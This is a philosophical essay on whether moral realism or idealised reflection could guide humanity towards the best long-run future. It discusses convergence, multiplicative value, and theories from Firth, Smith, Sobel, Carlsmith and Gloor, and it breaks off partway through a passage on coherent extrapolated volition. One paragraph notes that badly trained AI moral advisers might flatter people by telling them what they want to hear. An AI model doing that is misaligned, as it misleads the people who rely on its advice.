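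Arvan thinks another kind of realist can welcome Cofnas's story. Enlightened self-interest realists believe that moral facts are facts about what is rational for people to do given their own ends. For example, slaves are better off free, and slaveholders who refuse to free them risk revolt. On this theory, self-interest leads people to moral truths when they learn that oppression is against the oppressors' long-term interests. Studying how liberalism spread could help to test the theory.

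This answer preserves a view that can fairly be called realism, but it gives little support to ultimate value. Arvan holds that moral facts depend on people's ends, so his theory is antirealist by Street's stricter definition, as is Railton's account of a person's good.

Like the unrest that Railton describes, the mechanism works best for people who can make trouble. Forethought observes that people have often overcome oppression by protesting, striking and organising, which chickens cannot do, though humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Engineers might one day design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy servitude. Empathy could help some of these beings, and Arvan allows for ends that come from sympathy, but sympathy has so far done little for chickens. The largest questions about the long-run future concern beings such as animals and digital minds, so even complete success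 for liberalism among adult humans would not settle them.

### Learning the truth without acting on it

Realism still seems to give people a better chance of agreeing, since there would be independent facts about value for them to agree on. Without such facts, people who reflect from different starting points may reach different views. But Forethought argues that realism makes motivation harder, because people may find the truth about value alien and not want to do what it requires. How this problem arises depends on how moral belief is connected to motivation.

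Internalists think that moral belief motivates by its nature, so anyone who really believes that stealing is wrong is at least somewhat more reluctant to steal. If they are right, a person who came to believe that hedonium was best would feel some pull towards building it. Forethought replies that someone might foresee this pull and choose not to find out whether hedonium is best. People sometimes avoid a lecture about their duty to give to charity, perhaps because they suspect that it would persuade them.

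Externalists think that somebody can sincerely accept a moral claim and be no more inclined to act on it. For example, a lecture might convince someone that she ought to give to charity without making her any more inclined to give. If externalists are right, everyone might learn the truth about value and be no more motivated to act on it.

Forethought is right that neither theory guarantees a good outcome, but the danger that people will avoid the truth is less convincing than the other. To avoid a truth deliberately, a person has to suspect roughly what it is. Someone who expects to learn that friendship is the greatest good has no motive to stop reading, and she may learn otherwise before she can stop. Children may also learn a moral theory before they have much to lose by it. Avoidance could keep a whole civilisation ignorant only if nearly everyone kept it up for a very long time, or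 if the people avoiding the truth stopped others from teaching it. Internalists also face the difficulty that the motivation a moral belief provides may be weak. A belief that stealing is wrong can make a man slightly more reluctant to steal without stopping him.

Indifference is easier to sustain because it takes no effort and doesn't depend on ignorance. Externalists therefore have more reason to worry that people will know the truth and ignore it.

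Both dangers also depend on how far the truth is from what people already want. If the solar future is the best one, most people would be glad to hear it. Realism allows the truth to be far from what people want but doesn't imply that it is, so someone who is confident that the two are close can be more hopeful than Forethought.

Convergence would be much easier if the realists who start from experience are right that anyone who feels great joy is inclined to believe it is good. Joy would then draw people with very different moral views, and perhaps aliens, in the same direction. But this would not be enough if ordinary people could not have the best experiences. Forethought compares such people to a bat, which can't learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. In that case, people pursuing joy for themselves would have no reason to create the strange minds that could feel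 the most joy.

### Better advice, more wealth and more patience

Optimists can argue that people might come closer to the good through better advice, greater wealth and the growing influence of patient people.

Bostrom speculates that human brains are badly suited to philosophy, and that even our most celebrated philosophers are barely capable of it. Machines that reason better than we do might settle questions that we have failed to answer for centuries. They could correct factual mistakes and point out errors in reasoning that people would recognise once shown. Each person might be able to run billions of simulations of how her views would develop over millions of years of thought. If most moral disagreement comes from ignorance and confused reasoning, people's moral views should become much more similar.

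Forethought expects machines to become better at ethics than any human, but notes that people will still choose what to ask them. Politicians tend to pick advisers who share their outlook and tell them how to pursue it. An environmentalist might likewise ask how best to protect nature without ever asking whether that is what matters most. Some people won't want moral advice at all. Someone buying a birthday present for his partner will probably still buy it even if he suspects that, after countless years of reflection, he would no longer think her interests deserved special weight.

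The machines could also explain their conclusions, but an argument may not persuade someone in an afternoon even if she would accept it after a million years of thought. To illustrate the difficulty, Forethought asks readers to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

The advisers may also be hard to train well. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a 2026 question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse points out that it is easier to train a machine in a skill when there are plenty of uncontroversial right answers to train it on. Moral reasoning has few, because people disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. A badly trained adviser might tell people what they want to hear, and they could easily mistake this for wisdom.

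The argument from wealth is that selfish wants run out sooner than generous ones. Forethought represents a person's preferences by the formula

U(x, y) = f(x) + y

where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on others. Each extra dollar she spends on herself adds less to f than the one before, while each dollar spent on others always adds the same amount. To take a made-up case, suppose that once she spends x million dollars on herself, another million is worth about 10/x to her, and that a million given away is always worth 1. She will keep ten million and give away the rest. With a fortune of twenty million she gives away half, and with ten billion she gives away 99.9%. Even a weak wish to do good would eventually direct nearly all of a large enough fortune.

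Forethought accepts that slow-fading wants like these will probably direct most of the resources in space, if anyone deliberately decides how to use those resources. But these wants need not be generous. Somebody might want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000, or want more galactic art installations than his rival has. Others might spend everything on a mistaken ideology.

Today's billionaires offer a rough test of whether wealth makes people generous. They hold about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. Most of them reinvest much of what they earn, so giving may be 20% to 50% of what they spend, though Forethought considers this hard to estimate. Some of the reinvested money may also go to good causes later. The figures therefore count only weakly against the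 optimist, but they don't suggest that wealth reliably makes people generous.

The last argument is that patient people will gradually come to own more of the world. Someone who cares equally about people in every century has a strong reason to save now and help more of them later. If two families start out equally rich, and the patient family's wealth grows at 3% a year while the impatient family's grows at 2%, the patient family will be about 17,000 times richer after a thousand years. Altruists might also have more children, for similar reasons. Their values could spread in both ways without anyone being persuaded or coerced.

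However, misers who want to enjoy their fortunes for a million years are also patient, and so are fanatics with long-term plans. If people divide up the galaxies within a century or two, saving will not have time to make much difference. Giving the future less weight might even be correct, in which case patient people would be winning because they had made a moral mistake.

Wealth and patience both favour people who want something on an enormous scale, whether or not it is worth having. Of the three changes, only good advice could direct them towards the truth about value, and only if they ask for it and are willing to follow it.

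### Why near-agreement may not be enough

A realist might be content with approximate convergence, assuming that people who got most of the important questions about 80% right would produce a future about 80% as good as the best. That depends on how the parts of a good future combine.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Imagine ten factors, each scored from 0 to 1, with a future that scores 0.8 on all of them. Its value is

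0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11% of the maximum. Raising every score to 0.9 brings the total only to about 35%. To reach half of the maximum, the future would need to score about 0.93 on every factor.

One bad mistake can do more damage than many small ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse list six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is about 0.02. They compare this to a person who has severe depression but whose life is going well in every other respect. Her wellbeing may be much closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives.

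They also consider what would happen if nobody aimed at the good and chance set each score. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average score is 0.5 and the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three futures in four would be worth less than 0.034. The factors could include how many people there are, what their lives are like and how they treat digital minds. If mistakes about these multiply, a civilisation can be right about nearly everything and still lose most of the value it could have had.

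But value may instead be the sum of the ten factors. If they contribute equally and independently, a future that scores 0.8 on each is worth 0.8 of the maximum. Near-agreement then produces a near-best future, and a total failure on one factor removes only a tenth of the maximum value.

Multiplication is clearly right in some cases. For a total utilitarian, the value of a population is the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing, so halving both leaves a quarter of the value. Multiplication is much less obviously right for beauty and friendship. If a future scores zero for beauty, multiplying the two scores makes it worthless, however much its people love one another. Most people who value beauty would say that such a future is worse than it could be, but not worthless.

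If the worst mistake on any factor could only halve the total, and the five scores were still set by chance, the expected value would be 0.75⁵, or about 24% of the maximum. The figure of 3% also assumes that the factors are independent, but a society that thinks carefully about digital minds probably thinks carefully about population size as well. In the extreme case, if all five factors always had the same score, the expected value would be one sixth of the maximum rather than 3%.

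The factors that determine value could also multiply within each place, with the results added up across places. If half the galaxies contained nearly perfect societies and the other half contained worthless ones, a total utilitarian would count the whole as about half as good as it could be, so mistakes would do the most harm if every society made the same ones.

The product model therefore illustrates how a good future might fall far short of the best one, and its numbers shouldn't be treated as estimates. Rejecting the model doesn't make a near-best future easy to reach, either. A hedonist cares about a single factor, joy, but some kinds of mind may produce a hundred times as much of it as others from the same energy. If people filled the galaxies with the less efficient kind, they would lose 99% of the value she hoped for, even though no factors are multiplied.

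### How good would a surviving future be?

In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that if humanity survived, the expected value of the future was less than 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments about convergence and compromise later moved his estimate closer to 10%, and after studying them in more depth he settled on 5% to 10%.

This estimate is an average over all the ways a surviving future might go, including those in which only a minority aims at the good and gets much of what it wants by bargaining, so it is not the probability that people will converge on the truth. A 10% chance of the best future, with a worthless one otherwise, would give the same figure as a guaranteed future one tenth as good as the best. Forethought thinks that widespread convergence is unlikely and that partial convergence combined with trade is more promising. The estimate is not based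 on a calculation and is best read as the considered judgement of someone who has thought about the question for a long time and changed his estimate by a factor of about ten.

The figure affects what MacAskill thinks people should work on. If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best one, removing every risk to survival would add 2% of the best future's value (20% of 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% of the missing 90%). By these figures, improving the future could add 36 times as much value as ensuring survival, although MacAskill allows that it may be much harder.

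Readers challenged Moorhouse on this outlook in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. One objected to treating the best future as an island that humanity must reach, and proposed thinking of society as a ship already sailing through better and worse waters. He agreed that the best futures occupy a very small region, but argued that, since Forethought itself expects humanity to miss the island, it might be wiser to improve the ship and head for good waters that are easy to reach.

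The objection is strongest where the two aims conflict. Someone who cared only about reaching the best future might hand all power to one promising ruler, which would most likely lead to a bad future. But the estimate of 5% to 10% is an average, and a higher average is worth having even if nobody reaches the best future. Someone can therefore accept the estimate and still prefer steady improvements to a gamble like that.

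Moorhouse warns against taking a small percentage to mean that a future is bleak. People in a world worth one hundred-thousandth of the best possible future could still have more joy, freedom and discovery than everyone in history so far. The percentage would be low only because things could have been so much better.

Another reader argued that future people will be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neither good nor bad on average. He pointed out that they may redesign themselves and their descendants, and that evolutionary pressures may select their beliefs. These are reasons to be unsure what the future will be like, but they don't show that the good would cancel out the bad.

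Moorhouse replied that someone can coherently remain hopeful on any of four grounds. She might want whatever is ultimately valuable and trust people to converge on it. She might want what she would value after ideal reflection and expect the future to follow a similar process. She might be satisfied if her own part of the future went well and the rest avoided anything morally repugnant. Or she might be able to get what she wants by trade, because people with other values could provide it while giving up little. Moorhouse thinks all four grounds are less secure than they first appear, though not doomed. The prospect of people becoming very different from us troubles him least on the first ground, because a realist has no stake in keeping human values as they are. But a realist does need the changes to lead towards the truth, and neither the history of liberalism nor the promise of better advice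 offers much assurance that they will.

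## Idealised reflection: judging the future by what a person would want on reflection

Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can still suspect that her own view of the future is wrong. Suppose Nora recoils from the hedonium future but wonders whether she still would after ideal reflection. By the standard of idealised values, the better future relative to her is the one she would prefer after that reflection.

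The standard has a simple schema:

X is good relative to A if and only if, and because, A would value X after process P.

X can be anything from a glass of water to a whole future, and "relative to A" means that X gives A a reason to pursue it, though perhaps nobody else. A realist could accept the schema without the words "and because". She might think that friendship is good whether or not anyone values it, and that anyone who reflected well would notice this. With those words included, friendship is good relative to A only because A would value it after reflection.

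The process starts from Nora's present values, including any that conflict. It adds facts, such as how hedonium feels from the inside, and corrects errors. If she prefers the solar future to hedonium, hedonium to an empty universe, and an empty universe to the solar future, her preferences are circular and she has to give one up. She also needs time, which might be an afternoon or a million years, and a rule for stopping. If she would favour the solar future after a hundred years of thought, hedonium after a thousand, and the solar future again after ten thousand, the verdict depends on when she stops.

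Some agents would not need this process. Carlsmith imagines a robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" into the part of its memory that fixes its goals. Anyone who wants to know what is good relative to the robot can look there. People have no such place in their heads, only a messy mix of wants, habits and principles, which the process has to turn into something definite. This also means that nobody can check whether the process has preserved Nora's real values, since on this view her real values are whatever the process produces.

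### How a person can be mistaken

The view is meant to explain how people can be wrong about value in a world without moral facts. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) gives some examples. A thirsty man wants to drink what is in a glass until he learns it is poison. Another man wants to see somebody hanged until he learns that the person is the defence lawyer. Both change their minds for the better, apparently because of what they learned.

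In one of Carlsmith's cases, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot that mischievous aliens built. In another, Giovanni thinks he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, but may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. He also thinks the two situations don't differ morally. In a third, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. A defender of idealised values can say that all three are making a mistake, or at least might be.

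Alfred's mistake is easy to correct, because he wants a conscious animal to be happy and in fact there isn't one. But Giovanni can't learn which of his three beliefs to drop from any fact about suits or children. Carlsmith wonders whether the view appeals to people partly because they think of cases like Alfred's when they hear it described, but most of the difficulties arise in cases like Giovanni's.

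The view implies that a perfectly consistent, fully informed person who wanted as much suffering as possible would, like the fully informed slaveholder, be making no mistake relative to his own values.

### Observers, advisers and rational agents

Philosophers have filled in the schema in several ways, and they disagree about whether everybody's answers have to match.

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed judging acts by the reactions of an ideal observer, who knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake or favourites, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. An act is right if every such observer would approve of it. Because the observer is nobody in particular, the verdict is the same for everyone. But there is a verdict only if all ideal observers would react alike. If some would favour the solar future and others hedonium, neither future would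 be better on Firth's analysis.

In Railton's account, each person's adviser is a fully informed version of themselves. Lonnie's good depends on what his adviser, Lonnie-Plus, would want Lonnie to want, rather than what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because the two are in different situations. Someone who knows every street in a city has no use for a map, but he would want a lost version of himself to have one. Lonnie's adviser and his neighbour's adviser can recommend different drinks without either being wrong.

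David Lewis's version leaves open how much agreement is needed. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (2009) holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For him, to value a thing is to want to want it, and conditions are ideal when we are as fully acquainted with it in imagination as possible. He also asks who "we" are. A few people who would never come to value friendship are enough to stop it being a value if "we" means all human beings, but not if "we" means the speaker and people like her. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this kind of disagreement a recurring problem for such theories.

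Lewis first presented his theory in a symposium with Michael Smith and Mark Johnston, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). Smith's part begins with three claims that are each plausible but seem inconsistent: moral judgements express beliefs, anyone who makes a moral judgement has some motive to act on it, and motives consist partly of desires, which beliefs alone don't seem able to supply. Smith's solution is that a belief about what we have reason to do is a belief about what we would want if we were fully rational. A woman who thinks she would want to give to charity if she were fully rational, but doesn't want to, is irrational by her own standards. This explains why such beliefs tend to motivate people.

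In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith added that all fully rational agents would want the same things to happen in the same circumstances. If they wouldn't, he thought, there would be no reasons for action. This position is risky, because if Nora and her brother both became fully rational and she then preferred hedonium while he preferred the solar future, Smith would have to say that neither had any reason for their preference.

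In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) instead defends a kind of theory on which what is good for someone depends on desires that reason doesn't dictate, so two people can know everything, reason perfectly and still want different things. He is writing about wellbeing, though he thinks his arguments also apply to reasons for action. Applied to futures, this kind of theory implies that hedonium can be better relative to Nora and the solar future better relative to her brother.

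Smith's version would therefore give a single ranking of futures, as ultimate value does, but it fails if people don't converge on reflection. Sobel's version still works in that case, though there may then be as many rankings as there are people.

### Can one mind know every option?

In most of these theories, the idealised person has a great deal of information. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes this ideal as a bird's-eye view of all the lives a person might lead, including the person's own point of view within each life. Rosati doubts that the ideal can do what these theories need it to do.

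Sobel made a similar objection using the example of a first kiss. To compare all her possible first kisses, a fully informed woman would have to know what each was like. But after the first few, she could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never kissed anyone. Some experiences depend on not having had others, so no one person can have them all. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's related complaint that full information removes the limits that shape how we value things. People who know they will die may treasure an evening with a friend partly because they won't have many more, and a being that had already lived every possible evening might not understand why.

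The problem is worse for whole futures than for kisses. The people of the solar future have never felt the euphoria of hedonium, and their contentment may depend partly on that. A mind that remembered the euphoria would no longer experience their contentment as they do, and a mind that felt only euphoria would not understand friendship.

One reply is to require less of the idealised person. Sobel points out that Lewis requires only perfectly accurate powers of imagination, and that the philosopher Bernard Williams required only the absence of false beliefs. A person can learn that a glass contains petrol rather than gin without having lived every life. These weaker requirements work well when the options are familiar. But a woman who has no false beliefs about hedonium may have no idea what it is like, and we could then learn little from her lack of interest in it.

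Rosati also doubts that a fully informed self would have any authority over the actual person. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A self that has absorbed so much may care about very different things. Beaulieu explains part of her case in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. Full-information theories identify a person with her present motives, so they seem unable to help somebody who is asking what kind of person to become. Beaulieu replies that people's ideals are among their motives. If a timid man admires courage, that admiration is one of his present motives. That is true, but it doesn't determine how much weight his admiration should have against his fear.

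Carlsmith illustrates the worry about authority by imagining a version of himself with full information. He thinks it would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy, so he calls it galaxy Joe. Its ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny flowing mirrors, which compute something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says that what they compute is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and thinks it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith imagines that he can create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

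Under the schema, galaxy Joe is right if the process that produced him was the correct one. Carlsmith isn't sure he should listen to galaxy Joe. He asks whether someone deciding to put down a dog should consult the nearest galaxy-sized mind that used to be a dog. If that seems absurd, defenders of idealised values have to explain what makes humans different.

### Why idealise at all?

The philosopher David Enoch asked a more basic question in *Why idealize?* (2005). It makes sense to replace a watch's failing battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch couldn't be wrong, even with a failing battery. Enoch thinks idealised values face the same difficulty. If Nora's attitudes make futures good, it seems her present attitudes can't be wrong, so there is no reason to improve them before using them to judge futures.

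Defenders can answer that a theory based on present desires has absurd results, such as making poison good for the thirsty man. Enoch grants that idealising might avoid these results, but he considers it ad hoc. He thinks people want a theory that ties a person's good closely to the person as she is, and when her actual desires give the wrong answers, they substitute the desires of somebody better informed without any independent reason to do so. People who are unsure what to want do try to imagine their options more fully, but Enoch thinks this only shows that they believe, perhaps wrongly, that they are discovering a value that was already there. He allows that his objection is weaker against philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

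Sobel answers with the example of a company that wants to know which flavour of ice cream somebody likes best. It might have him rinse his mouth between samples, make sure he is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. It can do this without any idea of which flavour he ought to like. The precautions ensure that he is reacting to the taste of the ice cream and not to something else, such as toothpaste. Similarly, a woman might long to marry her school sweetheart without knowing that they would make each other miserable. She wants the marriage she imagines, and Sobel says that, in a sense, she doesn't want the marriage as it would actually be. A desire based on an accurate picture is more plausibly a desire for the thing itself.

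He also denies that better-informed desires are alien to the person. Travellers ask local people where to eat, and few refuse to ask for fear of acquiring a desire that isn't really their own. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. *Normative Reasons* defends idealising on other grounds. Even if an object's colour depends on how it looks to us, some viewing conditions can still have more authority than others. A white shirt, for example, is still white under a red lamp. On this account, when we talk about reasons we assume only that people can misrepresent things, which doesn't require facts about value independent of us.

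Sobel's answer gives a good reason to add facts, but it doesn't explain why Nora should also spend a million years thinking, become consistent, or lose the desires she is ashamed of. The ice cream test works because the taster's sense of taste stays the same throughout. If the test lasted so long that his sense of taste changed, the result would no longer show which flavour he had liked. Long moral reflection might change Nora that much.

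### Choosing the process

Carlsmith asks whether an altruist's idealising process should include reading a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. She will think the novel enlightened her if she reads it, but will go on thinking of it as a kind of brainwashing if she doesn't. He asks the same about a machine that gives people such bliss that they come to regard time spent in it as the highest good. A defender of idealised values needs some way to tell insight from tampering, but can't check the result against the truth about value, because the process is supposed to determine that truth.

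Full information is the best candidate for a process of reflection that is correct for everyone, since it leaves a person nothing more to learn about the world, but it may not be enough. If a few facts don't settle which of his three beliefs Giovanni should give up, all the facts may not either. Someone still has to decide how much to trust intuitions about cases and how much to trust simple principles. Physicists prefer simple theories partly because such theories have often turned out to be true. If there is no independent truth about value, that success is no reason to prefer simple moral theories. The order of learning may also matter. A woman who reads the Stoics before she falls in love may end up with different values from one who falls in love first, even if both eventually have the same information.

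Another option is to let each person's present attitudes determine her process of reflection. If Nora trusts calm reflection more than anger, for instance, she would reflect calmly. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else. Similarly, a group that disagrees about voting rules can't settle the matter by voting under the best rule, because its members disagree about which rule is best. It is also unclear why wishes about one's own desires should take priority over the desires themselves. Harriet wants her colleague to suffer and wants not to want it, and she has both desires now. And if a person's present views about reflection are beyond criticism, she can't be mistaken about them, though people do seem to make such mistakes. For example, someone might choose a process that locks in his religion before he has heard any argument against it.

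We could say that a person would choose a different process of reflection if they were wiser, and let that idealised version of them choose it. This is circular, because we need a process to find out what the idealised version would choose. Requiring that the person endorse the process afterwards doesn't help much, because a skilled brainwasher could turn someone into a lover of paperclips who was grateful for the treatment.

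There is also no natural place to stop checking the reflection. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, while another ten copies think about each step for just as long before approving it. He then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of approval. In practice, a person would stop when more checking was no longer worth it. But idealised reflection defines the good by an ideal process, and each process he describes seems to leave room for a better one.

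### What a reflection might look like

The difficulty of choosing becomes clearer when someone tries to describe the process in detail, as Lukas Gloor does in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He distinguishes a person's reflection environment, the options and tools she has while she reflects, from her reflection strategy, which is how she uses them.

Gloor's favourite environment for reflection is a comfortable place to think, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser that knows every school of philosophy and tries to be neutral. The person reflecting can talk to simulations of famous thinkers. She can send copies of herself through other lives, to see what she would value if she had been born poor or had read the same philosophers in a different order, and the copies can write reports for her or even decide on her behalf. At the end she states her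 values precisely to the adviser, and these count as her idealised values.

She has to make judgement calls at every stage. If she reflects alone for years, loneliness may distort her thinking. If she brings her friends, she may adopt their values out of affection. She has to decide whether to trust a copy whose mind she has enhanced. The peace of the mansion may also affect her values. Some people become devoted to a cause because others are suffering and time is short, but in the mansion the outside world is paused and nobody needs help. She may come out caring more about building a splendid future and less about stopping present injustice.

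Reflection also has obvious dangers. She might try some simulated pleasures as an experiment and emerge centuries later, having forgotten why she started. Or she might taste a sweet so delicious that she becomes convinced of a morality centred on sweets, and this could feel to her just like being persuaded.

Gloor places strategies for reflection on a spectrum from open-minded, where people try to learn as much as they can before committing themselves, to conservative, where they protect some of their present convictions. He thinks hardly anybody should be at either extreme, and no point between them is best for everyone. Open-minded people have to become more conservative eventually, or they would never reach a conclusion. And if somebody is competent to do something as strange as designing a sequence of experiments on copies of herself, she may be at least as competent to judge some moral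 questions now.

A reader who was confused about consciousness and much else asked Gloor how it could be safe to form convictions when he might later hear better arguments. Gloor replied that having a conviction means little more than being very confident that you won't change your mind, and that you can still listen to other arguments. This makes early convictions less dangerous than they sound, but it doesn't show that anyone's confidence is justified, and the reader's confusion is a good reason for him to wait before forming convictions.

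### Treating the remaining choice as one's own

Different processes might still lead to similar conclusions. If they don't, a defender of the standard can accept some vagueness, just as we accept that some men are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Carlsmith notes that almost none of the people he might plausibly become would want to spend the universe's resources on eating bricks, so he can be confident that this would be a mistake. This suggests a cautious version of the standard, by which one future is better than another relative to Nora if every reasonable process would lead her to prefer it. A universe full of torture could still count as bad by this standard, but neither hedonium nor the solar future would count as better than the other if some reasonable processes favoured each.

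Nora could also proceed in small steps. She might first get some sleep, then read more and live a little longer, letting her slightly wiser self choose each next step. This is sensible, and she would probably trust somebody a few steps ahead of her more than she trusts herself. The problem remains, because many small steps can lead to galaxy Joe, and different first steps can lead to different places.

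Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to choose. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend need not obey that self. If the friend would become a villain under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he can decide what to do about it. Carlsmith still values imagined wiser selves as advisers, but he thinks a person partly creates her values when she decides which advisers to trust.

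Gloor largely agrees. He calls a person's values under-defined if even all the facts about her beliefs and psychology wouldn't settle which values are hers. He doesn't consider this irrational, as long as she understands it. One person may be happy to leave part of the question open. Another may find one view strongly appealing and commit to it, knowing that equally thoughtful people will commit to others. Gloor compares the second person to a marathon runner who knows that sprinters are just as fit in their own way.

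This affects whether people should defer to reflection in the hope that all processes lead to the same place. Somebody with no firm views has nothing to lose by deferring, because they will get the right answer if the processes converge, and any answer is as good as any other if they don't. But a woman who already cares deeply about preventing suffering could come out of the process caring about something else. If there was no correct answer to find, she has given up something she cared about for a result that depended on which books she read first.

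I think this is the most honest reply available to an antirealist, but it has a problem, which Carlsmith recognises. When Nora settles a question by choosing, her choice creates the standard for a correct answer, so she can't be mistaken about it. But the reason for idealising in the first place was to explain how people can be mistaken about such questions.

### Ten free choices

If people's idealised values differ, a future that is nearly the best possible by one person's values may be poor by another's. Forethought argues that this is likely if moral realism is false. On the simplest subjectivist view, a person judges futures by her present preferences, so convergence would be accurate by her standard only if everyone came to want what she wants now. That won't happen, because each person cares more about avoiding his own starvation than about other people avoiding theirs. Judging by idealised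 preferences makes agreement easier, but only if different people's processes of reflection lead to the same values.

People would agree on reflection if one process of reflection were objectively correct. But most people become subjectivists because they distrust claims of objective correctness about value, so it would be odd for them to accept one about how to reflect. If each person instead reflects in the way she prefers, Forethought doubts that many will agree, because ethics has many free parameters, which are questions that neither facts nor logic can answer.

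Two people might both become classical utilitarians on reflection and still disagree about which possible experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has ever had. If there are no moral facts, nothing about the experiences themselves makes one more valuable than another. People who aren't utilitarians must also decide whether anything besides wellbeing matters, how to trade one good against another, and whether twice as much of a good is twice as valuable. The outcome also depends on choices about how to reflect, such as how far a person is willing to move from her starting views. Forethought compares two people agreeing on all this through shared human preferences to both of them picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

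A small calculation shows how disagreements add up. Suppose that two people have to make ten choices and that, for each one, the probability that they agree is 0.9. If the choices are independent, the probability that they agree on all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35%. With twenty choices it falls to 12%, and with fifty to about half of one per cent. If they agree on each choice only half the time, they will agree on all ten about once in a thousand times.

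Independence means that whether two people agree on some of the choices is no evidence about whether they agree on the rest. This is unlikely to be quite true, because someone who loves simple theories may be drawn to a single good, to linear value and to overriding awkward intuitions, so two such people would agree on several choices at once. Suppose that half of all pairs are like-minded and agree on each choice with probability 0.99, while the other half agree with probability 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that a random pair agrees on all ten rises to about 51%. If a single trait determined every answer, that chance would be 90%. Dependence can also lower the chance. If every pair disagreed about exactly one of the ten choices, they would still agree on each choice 90% of the time on average, but no pair would agree on all ten.

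The chance that two people agree on every choice can also be low when much of the population agrees. Suppose there are ten choices, each with two options, and everyone independently has about a 95% chance of picking the more popular option each time. Any two people then agree on a given choice about 90% of the time, and about 58% of people pick the popular option on all ten. More than half the population would therefore hold the same view, although two people chosen at random would usually differ on at least one choice.

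The probability of 0.9 is invented, and Forethought's argument suggests that it is far too high for questions with a vast range of possible answers. The outcome also depends on how much each disagreement matters. At 0.9, two people have a 74% chance of agreeing on at least nine of the ten choices. If a single disagreement matters little, most people would find one another's best futures nearly as good as their own. If the disagreement is about which experiences are worth having, each person could think the other's best future lacks almost everything of value. Forethought expects disagreements to matter a lot because it thinks only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. But reflection might also leave Nora with values that many different futures satisfy, and then she and her brother could differ on half the choices and both be content.

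### Conditions for defending the view

A defender of idealised reflection has to describe the idealising process and justify each part of it. Sobel's argument justifies correcting mistaken ideas about the options, so the view is strongest where people disagree because they have the facts wrong. A defender who adds millions of years of thought or large changes to the mind needs a further argument that the resulting person still represents the original one.

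She also has to decide what to say if people's answers differ. If she follows Smith, she needs grounds for expecting all rational agents to agree, but the free parameters make such agreement hard to believe. If she follows Sobel, she can keep the view even if they don't agree, but she has to say relative to whom whenever she calls a future better.

Anyone who judges the future this way has to accept that, even for one person, some futures may have no definite ranking until that person makes a choice that reflection could not settle. This is easier to accept if nearly all reasonable processes of reflection agree about the worst futures, which seems likely for most people. But if they disagree about whether to turn the galaxies into hedonium, Nora would have to make an irreversible choice without being able to call either answer a mistake, which is harder to accept.

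## Reflection by a whole society

If Nora settled on hedonium after a thousand years of thought and had the power to build it, her brother and everyone else would have to accept the result. Many people would object, however well she had reflected, and would rather judge the future by what a whole society would choose on reflection.

One person's idealising process needs starting values, a list of improvements and a rule for stopping. With many people, somebody also has to decide whose values to include, how to combine conflicting values, and who runs the process. Suppose Nora favours hedonium on reflection and her brother favours the solar future. They have no joint preference without a rule for combining their views. If the rule is majority vote, the result depends on who else can vote, so whoever chooses the voters may also be deciding what happens to the galaxies.

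### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed one such process in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He suggested that the goal of a machine far more powerful than its makers should be to work out what humanity would want under better conditions. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, and that giving him box A wouldn't really help him. Extrapolating a volition means predicting it from a model of the person's mind.

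The machine would predict what people would want after four changes. They would know more, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes. They would think faster, so a man who planned to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would notice an easier way. They would be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, though he claims that Steve is dangerous. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together". People influence one another, often for the better, so Yudkowsky doesn't want the machine to predict what each person would become alone.

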